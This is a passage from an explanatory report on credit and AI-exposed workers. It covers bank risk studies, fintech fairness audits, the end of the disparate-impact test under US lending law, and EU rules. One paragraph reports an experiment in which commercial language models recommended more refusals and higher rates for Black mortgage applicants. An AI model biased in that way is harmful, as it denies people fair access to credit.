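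Assessed risk fell less for firms that relied heavily on labour, by about 3% compared with 7% for other firms. A translation agency, for example, might save money by using AI, but it could also lose customers who can now use AI themselves. A household that lives on wages is an extreme case, because it sells only labour and saves almost nothing when AI makes labour cheaper. The study covers only firms, so it does not show whether banks view households this way.

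Within exposed industries, banks also became relatively less favourable to the firms with the largest sales. The next table compares a market leader with the smallest firm in the same market when attention to AI rises by one standard deviation.

| | Market leader compared with smallest firm |
|---|---|
| Assessed default risk | about 8% higher than before, relative to the smallest firm |
| Credit used | 3.8% less |
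| Credit committed by banks | 2.4% less |
| Chance that a lending relationship ends in a given quarter | 1.2 points higher, from an average of 7.1% |
| Chance of adding a new lender in a given quarter | 0.6 points lower, from an average of 2.2% |

Leaders still benefited as their industries improved, but they lost part of their advantage over smaller rivals. They also lost some of their advantage in paying on time, even after Buchetti and colleagues allowed for the risk banks had already assigned to them. Banks may have foreseen this or reacted to early signs of trouble. The credit figures are also ambiguous, because leaders might have wanted to borrow less.

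The study is the best evidence that lenders can act on expectations about AI before its effects appear in borrowers' accounts. It also suggests that banks that lend heavily to an industry would act first. Banks with at least a tenth of their business lending in an industry changed their estimates for exposed firms 11% to 16% more than other banks that lent to the same firms. A long relationship with the firm made no difference. If household lending worked the same way, a bank that knew the insurance industry well might reconsider the claims handler's prospects before the bank she had used for twenty years.

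### When imports threatened jobs

Growing competition from imports, an earlier threat to many people's wages, led to more borrowing. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) found that household debt in the years before the 2008 crisis grew more in American regions whose manufacturers were more exposed to this competition, mainly because homeowners borrowed against their houses.

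House prices were rising in much of the country then, so lenders could feel safe even if a borrower's wages looked uncertain. Homeowners may also have borrowed because their incomes had fallen, so the extra debt may have reflected need as much as easy credit. The episode suggests that a threatened region can keep its access to credit while its houses hold their value. This is less reassuring for renters, or for homeowners in a town where AI has reduced both wages and house prices.

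### When regulators named a group's future income as a risk

In July 2026, three American regulators, the FDIC, NCUA and OCC, published *Interagency Guidance on Lending to Individuals Not Legally Authorized to Work*. They warned that these borrowers' ability to earn an income "may be subject to greater uncertainty" because the borrowers could lose their jobs, be unable to find other legal work or have to leave the United States. The regulators told lenders to consider whether such a borrower could still repay if her income stopped.

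The guidance followed an executive order President Trump issued in May. According to Mayer Brown's *Banking Agencies Issue Interagency Guidance on Lending to Non-Work Authorized Borrowers* (2026), the order directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider clarifying that possible deportation and lost wages could affect a borrower's ability to repay. The bureau issued a statement in June, which the three agencies summarised in their guidance as allowing, and in some circumstances perhaps requiring, lenders to consider information about a borrower's continuing ability to earn. The Federal Reserve had issued no similar guidance by mid-July, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies issue joint guidance on lending to individuals* (2026).

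Much of the reasoning would also fit workers threatened by AI:

- The agencies wrote that lenders typically consider whether income will continue "throughout the term of the credit obligation". For a thirty-year mortgage, that is ten times as long as Fannie Mae requires for income with an end date.
- Lenders may look for signs of weakness in a whole segment of loans, even if the borrowers have not missed a payment.
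- Borrowers who work for the same employer or in the same industry could all run into trouble at once. This is the risk that a lender with 1,000 claims handlers would face.

But the comparison is limited because AI exposure is only a rough measure for a whole occupation, while permission to work is a fact about one person that a lender can check. Losing that permission can also end her legal income at once. The agencies were carrying out an order about immigration, so they may treat other uncertain incomes differently. They described their guidance as a reminder of existing obligations, and there is no evidence yet of how much it has changed lending.

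Regulators accepted that lenders may doubt a borrower's future wages even when her payment record is good. If they also accepted such doubts about workers exposed to AI, such as a claims handler, a cautious bank might find it easier to refuse her a loan than to justify her approval to an examiner.

### Occupation and field of study

A lender that wanted to act on AI exposure would first need to know its borrowers' occupations. *JevRisk* (2026) describes a system that could use this information. A language model reads a customer's details and estimates the probability that the answer to each of a set of yes-or-no questions is yes. One question is about the risk of the customer's occupation, so the effect of that risk on the overall assessment is visible. The paper tests the system on data from the lenders Home Credit and Lending Club, but this does not show that any lender uses it.

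*JevRisk* treats occupation as a sign of income stability, and gives the example of a civil servant and a seasonal worker. A civil servant who processes forms has a steadier income today than someone who picks fruit every summer, but AI could reverse that, so a lender looking ten years ahead might prefer the fruit picker. A system that relied on the usual idea of a stable job would not account for this, while one that also factored in a job's exposure to AI could quickly make loans harder for office workers to get.

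Investors can also estimate exposure to AI without knowing anyone's occupation. Anderson and Kogler, writing for the mortgage analytics company RiskSpan, measured it by local area and used the results to stress-test American mortgages that fall outside the standard federal rules for safe loans. They found that the largest job markets were the most exposed. RiskSpan sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in lenders taking the risk seriously.

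Judging people by location would be a crude response. Suppose 30% of the workers in a town handle insurance claims and the rest have jobs that AI does not threaten. If the threat from AI raises each claims handler's probability of default to 40% and everyone else's is 5%, the town's average is 15.5%. A lender that recovered nothing after a default and paid 5% for its funds would have to charge everyone about 24% interest to break even. That rate would overcharge the other workers for their own risk and greatly undercharge the claims handlers.

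Signs of exclusion might appear first in private student loans, because students often have only their future wages to repay with, and their courses give a good idea of the work they hope to do. But no public evidence in 2026 showed that a private student lender had refused applicants, or charged them more, because AI threatened their field of study.

Such refusals could be hard to spot in any kind of lending. A model that never receives an applicant's occupation might still learn to treat payroll deposits from certain employers as a sign of risk. The lender might then explain a refusal by citing the applicant's income or debts, without mentioning AI. To find out whether lenders were acting on AI exposure, researchers would need to compare applicants with similar incomes, savings and payment records but different occupations.

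## Whether automated lenders have approved more people or fewer

Automated underwriting has probably let more people borrow, at least among those whose credit records make them look riskier than they are. Nobody has measured its total effect on access to credit. Most studies compare applicants by race, income, sex or age, and none shows how automated lenders treat people whose occupations AI threatens.

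### Approval, price, accuracy and default

Researchers have measured who got a loan, what it cost, how accurately the lender's model predicted repayment for each group, and how many borrowers later defaulted. Results that seem to conflict often come from measuring different things.

Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants at 12% interest, and two of them default. It then buys software that lets it charge those 50 people 11% and lend to 15 more people at 33%. Two of the original 50 still default, and so do three of the new borrowers. More people have loans and the original borrowers pay less, but the average interest rate has risen from 12% to about 16%, and the default rate from 4% to almost 8%. A researcher who looked only at prices or defaults might conclude that the software had made borrowers worse off.

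A high default rate in one group does not prove that a lender was lenient towards it. Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose default probability is 10% or less. In one group, half the people it accepts have a 2% probability and half have 8%, so 5% of them default. In another group, everyone it accepts has an 8% probability, so 8% default, although the lender held both groups to the same standard.

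More accurate predictions of risk can raise or lower the number of approvals, because lenders accept safe applicants they used to refuse and refuse risky ones they used to accept.

### Approvals and prices in the mortgage market

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared the mortgage rates charged by online lenders, often called fintechs, with those charged by conventional lenders. To rule out risk as an explanation for differences in price, they used loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee many American mortgages for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Because the guarantee covers default, a lender has no risk-related reason to charge different rates to borrowers who are similar on both measures.

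Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers with the same risk, both on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac and on FHA-insured loans. The extra interest came to more than $450 million a year. Fintechs had about the same rate gap as other lenders on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages, but a smaller gap on some FHA loans.

In an earlier draft, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) were more favourable to fintechs. They put the average gap in interest rates at 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home, or about $200 a year on a $250,000 mortgage, and estimated that fintechs' gaps were about 40% smaller. They suggested that lenders might charge more where they faced little competition or where borrowers were less likely to shop around, and software can do this as well as a loan officer can.

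According to the draft, conventional lenders refused Black and Latino applicants about 6% more often than similar applicants from other groups, while fintechs showed no such gap. The researchers called these results preliminary because they had to estimate some facts that lenders would have known.

More recent evidence suggests that loan officers' bias explains little of the remaining gap in mortgage approvals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data that included the recommendations of automated underwriting programs. These programs do not consider race, but they approved minority applicants less often, who tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the home's value. Measurable risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals. At least part of the remaining one to two percentage points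 was due to risks that the researchers could not observe directly.

Replacing loan officers with software would therefore probably do little more to equalise approvals, because most of the difference now comes from criteria that both use.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used data on close to 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 to study what would happen if lenders replaced traditional statistical models with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to be rated safer by machine learning than by the traditional models. In a simulation of the mortgage market, machine learning let slightly more people borrow but widened the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups.

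A model can have this effect without inferring anyone's race. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have low, moderate and high debts, and 2%, 3% and 13% of them default. A simple scorecard that adds the same amount of risk for each step up in debt would estimate 0.5%, 6% and 11.5%. A more flexible model could estimate all three correctly, which would lower the estimated risk for people with moderate debts and raise it for everyone else. A group with few members who have moderate debts would mostly lose from the change. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the wider differences in rates to this kind of flexibility, and less to the model's ability to infer race from other facts.

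### Scores that are less accurate for some applicants

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on their homes and incomes. They tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default. Because refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, Blattner and Nelson checked whether they later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

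Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that, given one randomly chosen person who later defaults and one who repays, a model assigns the higher risk to the one who defaults. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for other applicants. If it ranked 850 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly for other applicants, it would rank about 775 to 790 correctly for these groups.

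A better algorithm would not have fixed this. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, including machine-learning models that used hundreds of facts from credit reports, and the gap in accuracy hardly narrowed. About half of it came from differences in the records, such as short histories or few types of loan. The rest seems to have arisen partly because some people's defaults are harder to predict from anything in their past, perhaps because their incomes depend more on the state of the economy.

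Blattner and Nelson estimated that if credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others, the gaps in mortgage approval rates would shrink by up to half. Almost half of the additional minority applicants approved would be people whom lenders should have accepted, given their true risk.

This would matter to the claims handler if AI made her income harder to predict. Lenders might then learn as little from her long, clean credit record as they now learn from a short one. They would have to find new information about her prospects, and there might be none about events ten years away.

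### Good borrowers with weak credit records

New kinds of data can help lenders approve more people where better algorithms cannot. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael studied an American online lending platform that used alternative data, such as applicants' education, as well as credit records. They compared its decisions with those of a traditional model that the platform kept for reporting to regulators. Under the traditional model, applicants would have been about 70% more likely to be refused, and those accepted would have paid more. Applicants who were unlikely to default despite low credit scores and short credit histories gained the most from the platform's approach.

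That comparison shows what one platform would have done with a different model, but some of the applicants might have found a loan elsewhere. *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what happens across a market. It studied small firms that applied for loans through an online platform, which sent each application to several of its 111 lenders. About 70% of the lenders appeared to use cash-flow data from the firms' bank statements. The researchers could compare different lenders' decisions on the same application, so differences between applicants could not explain the results.

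Applying to a lender that used cash-flow data raised the chance of approval by 2.4 percentage points more for owners under 40 than for older ones, when the average chance was only about 20%. The benefit was concentrated among people with lower credit scores. Young people tend to have lower scores because a long history of repayment raises them.

To check if these lenders were simply taking more risks, Hair and colleagues looked at whether about 46,000 of the applicants' firms survived. Firms with young owners who had applied to cash-flow lenders were no more likely to fail. The result also held at a lender that assigned applications to loan officers at random.

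The researchers also identified applicants whose bank records made them look much riskier than their credit scores suggested. Lenders that used cash-flow data were no less likely than other lenders to approve them. In this market, the extra information seems to have helped some people without causing others to lose credit. Hair and colleagues point out that lending can grow in this way if lenders have enough money available. Lenders might treat signs of risk in bank records differently if a large share of applicants had just lost income.

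*Sharpening the Focus* (Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, 2025), a related study from the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, tested how much cash-flow data improved predictions on about 38,000 small-business loans from two online lenders.

| Borrowers | Increase in AUC from adding cash-flow data |
|---|---|
| All firms | 0.011 |
| Owners with credit scores below 700 | 0.015 |
| Owners with scores below 700 and firms less than five years old | 0.023 |

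An increase of 0.023 means that the model correctly ranks 23 more of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers. The gains went mostly to people whom lenders often refuse. Cash-flow data made some firms look much safer and others much riskier, and the share of young firms whose owners had low scores was 7.6 times as large in the safer group as in the riskier one. Part of that difference is expected, because the worst ratings under the old model had the most room to improve.

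Neither lender normally accepted owners with scores below 600, and one required at least 660, so the study could not show whether cash-flow data would help people with the worst records. The study's funders included Visa and Plaid, which supplied one lender with bank data and would profit if more lenders used it.

### Small firms and banks that adopt AI

Automation can affect access even if a lender never predicts default. In 2020 the American government created the Paycheck Protection Program to help small firms through the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them, so the lenders took no credit risk. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated fintech lenders. It also found that conventional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after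 automating their processing.

The possible reasons the researchers gave are that software makes small loans cheaper to process, lets a bank serve firms far from its branches, and leaves less room for an employee's prejudice. These benefits come from automating paperwork and do not show that software judges risk well.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that automation could also shift bank lending away from small firms. In *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* (2026), Spiegel and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco linked greater use of AI to a smaller share of small-business loans. The study, as reported in Nordqvist's *Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending* (2026), covered 1,006 banks from 2021 to 2025 and measured AI use by the skills banks asked for in job advertisements. Small-business and farm loans made up 12% of lending at banks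 with above-average AI hiring, compared with 21% at the others. Among small banks the shares were 13.3% and 21.4%, so bank size does not explain the difference.

Spiegel and colleagues suggest that AI is better at processing credit scores and accounts than at judging a business owner whom a local banker has known for years. Banks that use more AI might therefore prefer loans they can assess from records alone. But banks with complicated loan books may also have more reason to hire AI specialists. Nordqvist notes that job advertisements don't show which banks buy AI from outside suppliers, and 84% of the small banks had never advertised an AI-related job.

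Lending to small firms can grow even as their share of a bank's total lending falls. If a bank lends $1 billion and 21% of it goes to small firms, they get $210 million. If its total lending then grows to $2 billion and their share falls to 12%, they get $240 million.

An earlier study, the Census Bureau working paper *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), reports that the proportion of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used it more lent more to distant small firms, charged them lower interest rates and had fewer defaults among them. The effect was strongest in poorer areas and places with few banks. The study used banks' proximity to AI suppliers to separate the effect of AI from other differences between banks, so it is better evidence of causation than the San Francisco study.

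Both results could be right. AI may help a bank judge a distant firm by its records, while other kinds of lending grow faster. A distant firm with good accounts would gain, but a local firm that relied on its banker's trust could still lose.

### Audits of automated decisions

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had all the data that an automated lender used to judge applicants, which most outside researchers lack. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 through a large American platform where software made every approval and pricing decision. The platform could not ask applicants about race or sex, so it estimated sex from their names and race from their names and where they lived.

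The researchers compared how much the loans earned. If a lender prices risk correctly, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. An unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much.

| Borrowers | Annual return on their loans |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Women | 9.1% |
| Men | 8.3% |

Black borrowers and men therefore seem to have paid too little for their risk, and women too much. The lender set higher target returns for riskier loans, and its average targets for Black borrowers and men were relatively high, so it had not chosen to earn less from them.

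The lender would not share its risk estimates, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same data, without race or sex. Their model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but American law does not allow lenders to use them in this way.

This result and the finding that Black borrowers paid too much for mortgages can both be true. The mortgage study covered loans where someone other than the lender bore the risk of default, so the overcharge came from lenders' mark-ups. On personal loans, a lender's mistakes about default directly affect the price. The returns also cover only people who got loans, so they can't show whether the platform wrongly refused anyone.

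Large language models raise a different concern, because they learn from text instead of loan records. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes an experiment at Lehigh University in which researchers asked leading commercial models to assess mortgage applications. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Instructing the models to avoid bias greatly reduced the gap.

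That experiment shows what could happen if a lender let a general-purpose chatbot make decisions without testing it first, but it does not show how lenders' systems treat real applicants. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones it tested, and they may have the same biases, different ones or none.

### What it costs to equalise approvals

Many audits use a simpler measure, the ratio of one group's approval rate to another's. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, and people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Coots and colleagues point out that a low ratio may reflect real differences in risk. A lender can also raise the ratio without approving anyone new.

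Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 at 25% interest, pays 5% for its funds and recovers nothing after a default. It breaks even on borrowers with a 16% probability of default, so it refuses anyone riskier. It receives 100 applications from each of two groups:

| Default probability | People in group A | People in group B | Lender's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 30 | $137.50 |
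| 15% | 20 | 26 | $12.50 |
| 30% | 20 | 44 | −$175 |

The lender approves 80 people from group A and 56 from group B, a ratio of 0.70. It could raise the ratio to 0.80 in several ways.

| What the lender does | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | $12,950 |
| Approves eight of the riskiest people in B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | $11,550 |
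| Refuses ten people in A who have a 15% risk | 70 | 56 | 0.80 | $12,825 |
| Learns that eight people it refused in B have only a 5% risk | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | $14,050 |

Approving eight riskier people costs the lender $1,400, and two or three of them will probably default. Refusing ten people in group A costs only $125, so a lender that cared only about the ratio and its profits would refuse them, and fewer people could borrow. Finding safe borrowers the lender had overlooked would be best for everyone, but that requires better information.

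Lenders can also change the model instead of individual decisions. Alcarva (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, using 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. None of the models used sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity. The ratios compare a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and social position, with other applicants.

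| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model trained so that its scores reveal little about group membership | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network was more accurate than the simple model but treated the groups less equally. The adjusted model lost some of that accuracy but was still more accurate than the simple one. Another method, which changes how much each past loan counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced the AUC by 0.011, which means the model would rank 11 more of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers wrongly.

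For this lender, then, making approval rates more equal reduced accuracy only slightly. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, not how much money the lender would lose or whether total approvals rose. Equalizing approval rates could also lead to much larger losses if a group's incomes had really fallen. However much a lender reweighted its past loans to claims handlers, those who had lost their jobs would still be unable to repay.

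### When many incomes fall together

Most of these results come from periods when the typical borrower had a steady income. A model trained on such periods could fail in two ways if AI lowered many people's pay at the same time.

A model might still rank borrowers correctly but underestimate everyone's risk. Suppose it gives a borrower a 5% probability of default, so a lender that recovers nothing after a default charges about 10.5% to break even. If her true risk has risen to 15%, the lender will lose about 11 cents on every dollar lent. If everyone else's risk has also tripled, the model's AUC will hardly change. A lender that monitored only the AUC would not notice the problem until it lost money.

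The model's ranking of borrowers might also become wrong. Suppose office workers have a 2% probability of default and manual workers 8%, and a model ranks them accordingly. If a lender has 100 borrowers of each kind, the model's AUC is about 0.66. If AI then raises the office workers' risk to 20% while the manual workers' stays the same, the AUC falls to about 0.38, which is worse than chance. Something like this happened in the housing crisis of 2007–2009, when missed mortgage payments rose markedly among people with high credit scores.

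The pandemic was only a limited test of how automated lending performs when borrowers lose income. Millions of Americans stopped earning within a few weeks in 2020, while borrowers were still repaying the three-year loans from 2019 that Coots and colleagues studied. Those loans still earned the platform between 7.7% and 9.1% a year, depending on the group. But the government sent money to most households and temporarily increased unemployment benefits, and many lenders let people postpone payments. This suggests that a model's loans can stay profitable through a sudden loss of work when public money replaces much of the lost pay and most jobs come back, but it is little guide to what would happen if wages fell for good.

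The loans to Black-owned firms are no better as a test of prediction, since the government had guaranteed them.

An automated lender relying on old data would at first make too many loans to people like the claims handler, because the data would contain no examples of such people losing their careers to AI. Cash-flow data would help only after her pay began to fall. The two lenders in the FinRegLab study looked at three and six months of bank statements, which would reveal a recent pay cut but not one several years away.

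Lenders can retrain their models, but they first have to wait to see which borrowers default. If a lender counts defaults over twelve months, as in the Southern European data, it cannot learn the full outcome of a loan until a year after making it. By then it may have made thousands more loans on the same terms.

The correction could then go too far. If the lender's data identified the first claims handlers to default only as insurance company employees, a retrained model would also rate their colleagues with safe jobs as bad risks until the lender collected data that distinguished the two groups.

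## Whether law or public lending would keep credit open

An American lender that refused loans to all claims handlers because it expected AI to replace them would probably not break federal discrimination law. Governments could still keep credit available through guarantees, public lenders and similar measures, but somebody would have to cover the losses if borrowers' incomes never recovered.

The main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress first passed to stop lenders from discriminating against women. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists the grounds on which lenders may not discriminate:

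- race, colour, religion or national origin
- sex or marital status
- age, provided the applicant can legally sign a contract
- income from public assistance
- good-faith use of consumer credit rights, such as disputing an error in a credit report

Occupation and AI exposure are not on the list. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally lets a lender consider any information it does not use to discriminate on one of these grounds. A lender may therefore ask the claims handler what she does for a living and count the answer against her. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, adds family status and disability but not occupation.

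### When everyone is refused alike

These laws concern differences in how lenders treat groups of people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 150 of the men and 400 of the women work in occupations that AI threatens. The table shows three policies a lender might follow.

| Lender's policy | Men approved | Women approved | Women's approval rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
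| Approves 80% of all applicants | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Refuses the threatened occupations and approves 80% of the rest | 680 | 480 | 0.71 |
| Refuses almost everyone who lives on wages | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The second policy might lead women to complain of discrimination. The third would shut out far more people, but comparing men and women would reveal no problem, and neither Act gives anyone a right to a loan.

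In practice, lenders would rarely refuse all groups at the same rate. If they approved only people with property, for example, they would approve white applicants more often than Black ones. But a court would probably accept that a lender needs some assurance of repayment, so even a successful lawsuit would be unlikely to reopen credit to people with neither wages nor property.

### The end of the effects test

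The second policy in the table has a disparate impact, meaning that it is neutral on its face but harms a protected group, whether or not the lender intended it to. Until July 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test" for this. If a lender's rule fell much more heavily on women, the lender had to show that the rule met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal method would have worked about as well. Women in threatened occupations could have argued that the lender should have looked at what each of them did at work, but a lender with good evidence that the women's incomes were about to fall might still have won.

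In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removed the test, effective 21 July. Under Regulation B, neutral criteria now violate the Act only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that refused people in certain occupations because of a forecast about AI would not break the law, even if most of them were women, unless it chose those occupations in order to avoid lending to women.

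The Bureau argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and contains no language about effects. It thinks the old test came from congressional committees' reports on the bill. It also worries that the test could push lenders to balance approvals by race, which might be unconstitutional. In *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, the trade association America's Credit Unions supported the change, partly because it thought the old wording discouraged lenders from trying inclusive programmes. According to GAO (2026), the federal audit office, the Bureau expects lenders to spend less on compliance but lacks the data to estimate how much less.

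Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) gives the critics' legal argument. When Congress wrote the Act, the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate-impact claims in employment law, and the Senate committee's report cited that approach as its model. Regulators of both parties applied the disparate-impact test for almost 50 years, and Congress amended the Act several times without removing it.

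The two sides disagree mostly about how much the laws' exact wording matters. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying partly on a phrase about making housing "unavailable", which describes a result. The credit law has no such phrase, which supports the Bureau's interpretation. But judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law after a 2024 Supreme Court decision, so a borrower can still sue and ask a court to reject that interpretation.

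The National Fair Housing Alliance has also challenged the rule itself in a federal court in Washington. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the alliance argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the Bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it, and that the 32-day comment period was too short. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considered the case.

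Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under two other kinds of law. Mortgage applicants can use the Fair Housing Act, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims. Some states also have their own laws that cover car loans and credit cards. On the day the Bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact could still be illegal there, and Greenberg Traurig gives Illinois as another example. A claims handler in New York could therefore challenge a car loan decision that an identical applicant in a state without such a law could not.

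Borrowers may have to find the evidence themselves, because federal examiners are doing less to look for it. The OCC's examiners have stopped looking for disparate impact, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*. Its commentator welcomed the change as good for the use of AI in credit. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, disagrees, arguing that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking data and that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect this.

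Congress might loosen the rules further. In September, Common Cause and others (2026) wrote to Senate leaders about a clause in a digital-assets bill that would let financial firms test AI with exemptions from existing laws. The groups fear these exemptions could cover fair-lending law.

### Special credit programmes

The April rule also restricted special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders favour disadvantaged groups in ways that would otherwise be illegal. Profit-making lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If they use another protected characteristic, such as age, they must show that each borrower would have been refused without the programme because of that characteristic. The old rule required them to show only that members of the group would probably be refused or offered worse terms. In August, the OCC (2026) and six other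 federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to offer these programmes, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

None of this would stop a bank from creating a programme for people who had lost their jobs to AI. Occupation is not a protected characteristic, so a lender may favour or refuse claims handlers, provided it does not discriminate on a protected ground. Programmes for people with low incomes or for particular areas also remain legal. The main deterrent for a bank would be the money it expected to lose.

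### Would "your job may be automated" be a legal reason?

The April rule left the duty to explain refusals unchanged. A lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days and either give its main reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and accurate. Better Markets says regulators should reject any claim that a lender cannot comply because its model is too complex.

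A lender that refused someone because her occupation was likely to be automated could probably meet its duty to explain the refusal by saying so. The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB wrote that a lender whose algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession would probably break the rules by telling her she had "insufficient projected income." The circular is the Bureau's interpretation and does not bind courts, but it suggests that giving a vague reason would be riskier for a lender than giving the real one.

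The correct reason is harder to identify when a model relies on payroll deposits from certain employers instead of the applicant's occupation. The lender could truthfully name her employer as the reason, but she would not learn that the underlying problem was AI. If the model combined her employer with shorter hours and lower savings, the notice might list all three facts but omit the pattern that connected them.

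An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a lender must name any data company whose report contributed to the refusal. The claims handler could then correct a wrong employer or salary in the report, but not a forecast about claims handling, because her record would contain no error. The same article reports a Federal Reserve warning that employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending.

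Refusal notices could at least show researchers that lenders had begun to act on AI exposure. American mortgage lenders already report their reasons for refusals to the government. The standard categories include debt, credit history and employment history, but none covers the future of an occupation, so a lender would probably have to choose "other" and describe the reason in its own words. Researchers could see the change if many lenders did this, but if lenders chose "employment history" instead, it could look like an ordinary problem with applicants' past work.

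### What bank examiners look for

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), its guidance on AI for bank examiners. The title uses the Trump administration's name for AI. The guidance lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may review. Examiners can ask for stronger controls where a mistake would do more harm, and they judge risk more by how much a system is allowed to do than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money might need closer supervision than a powerful one that only drafts documents.

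The framework mainly covers generative AI and software agents. Ordinary models that predict default remain under the April guidance from the OCC and two other regulators. One set of guidance could therefore apply to the model that estimates the claims handler's probability of default, and another to the agent that reads her documents and sends the refusal.

The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes between a person who approves each decision and one who monitors the system and can intervene, and it lets banks decide which they need. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks' legal duties stay the same when they use AI, though an outcome may be harder to explain. But the framework creates no enforceable standards and mostly describes what banks "may" do.

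Better Markets criticised the OCC's AI guidance for banks on 23 November. The group said the guidance failed to address the risk that AI would refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It also said the OCC had left out the principle that a bank's directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and had been inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

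Some of this criticism is stronger than the rest. The framework does discuss directors and senior managers, but says only that they may set limits and name people to be accountable. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk and says banks need no separate limit on how much AI risk they accept, yet it later suggests that directors may set one. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, but an examiner could require little of a bank based on them.

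Better Markets is mainly concerned about people whom lenders refuse by mistake or without being able to say why. Even if the OCC accepted all of Better Markets' criticism, a bank could still refuse the claims handler as long as it had tested its forecast, explained it clearly and had a senior manager approve the policy.

### European limits on automated decisions

Applicants in the European Union have more protection from automated decisions. The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it only detects fraud. Suppliers will have to manage the software's risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Lenders will have to assess its possible effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

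The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by software, and its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the applicant explicitly consents or a law authorises it. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let applicants give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it.

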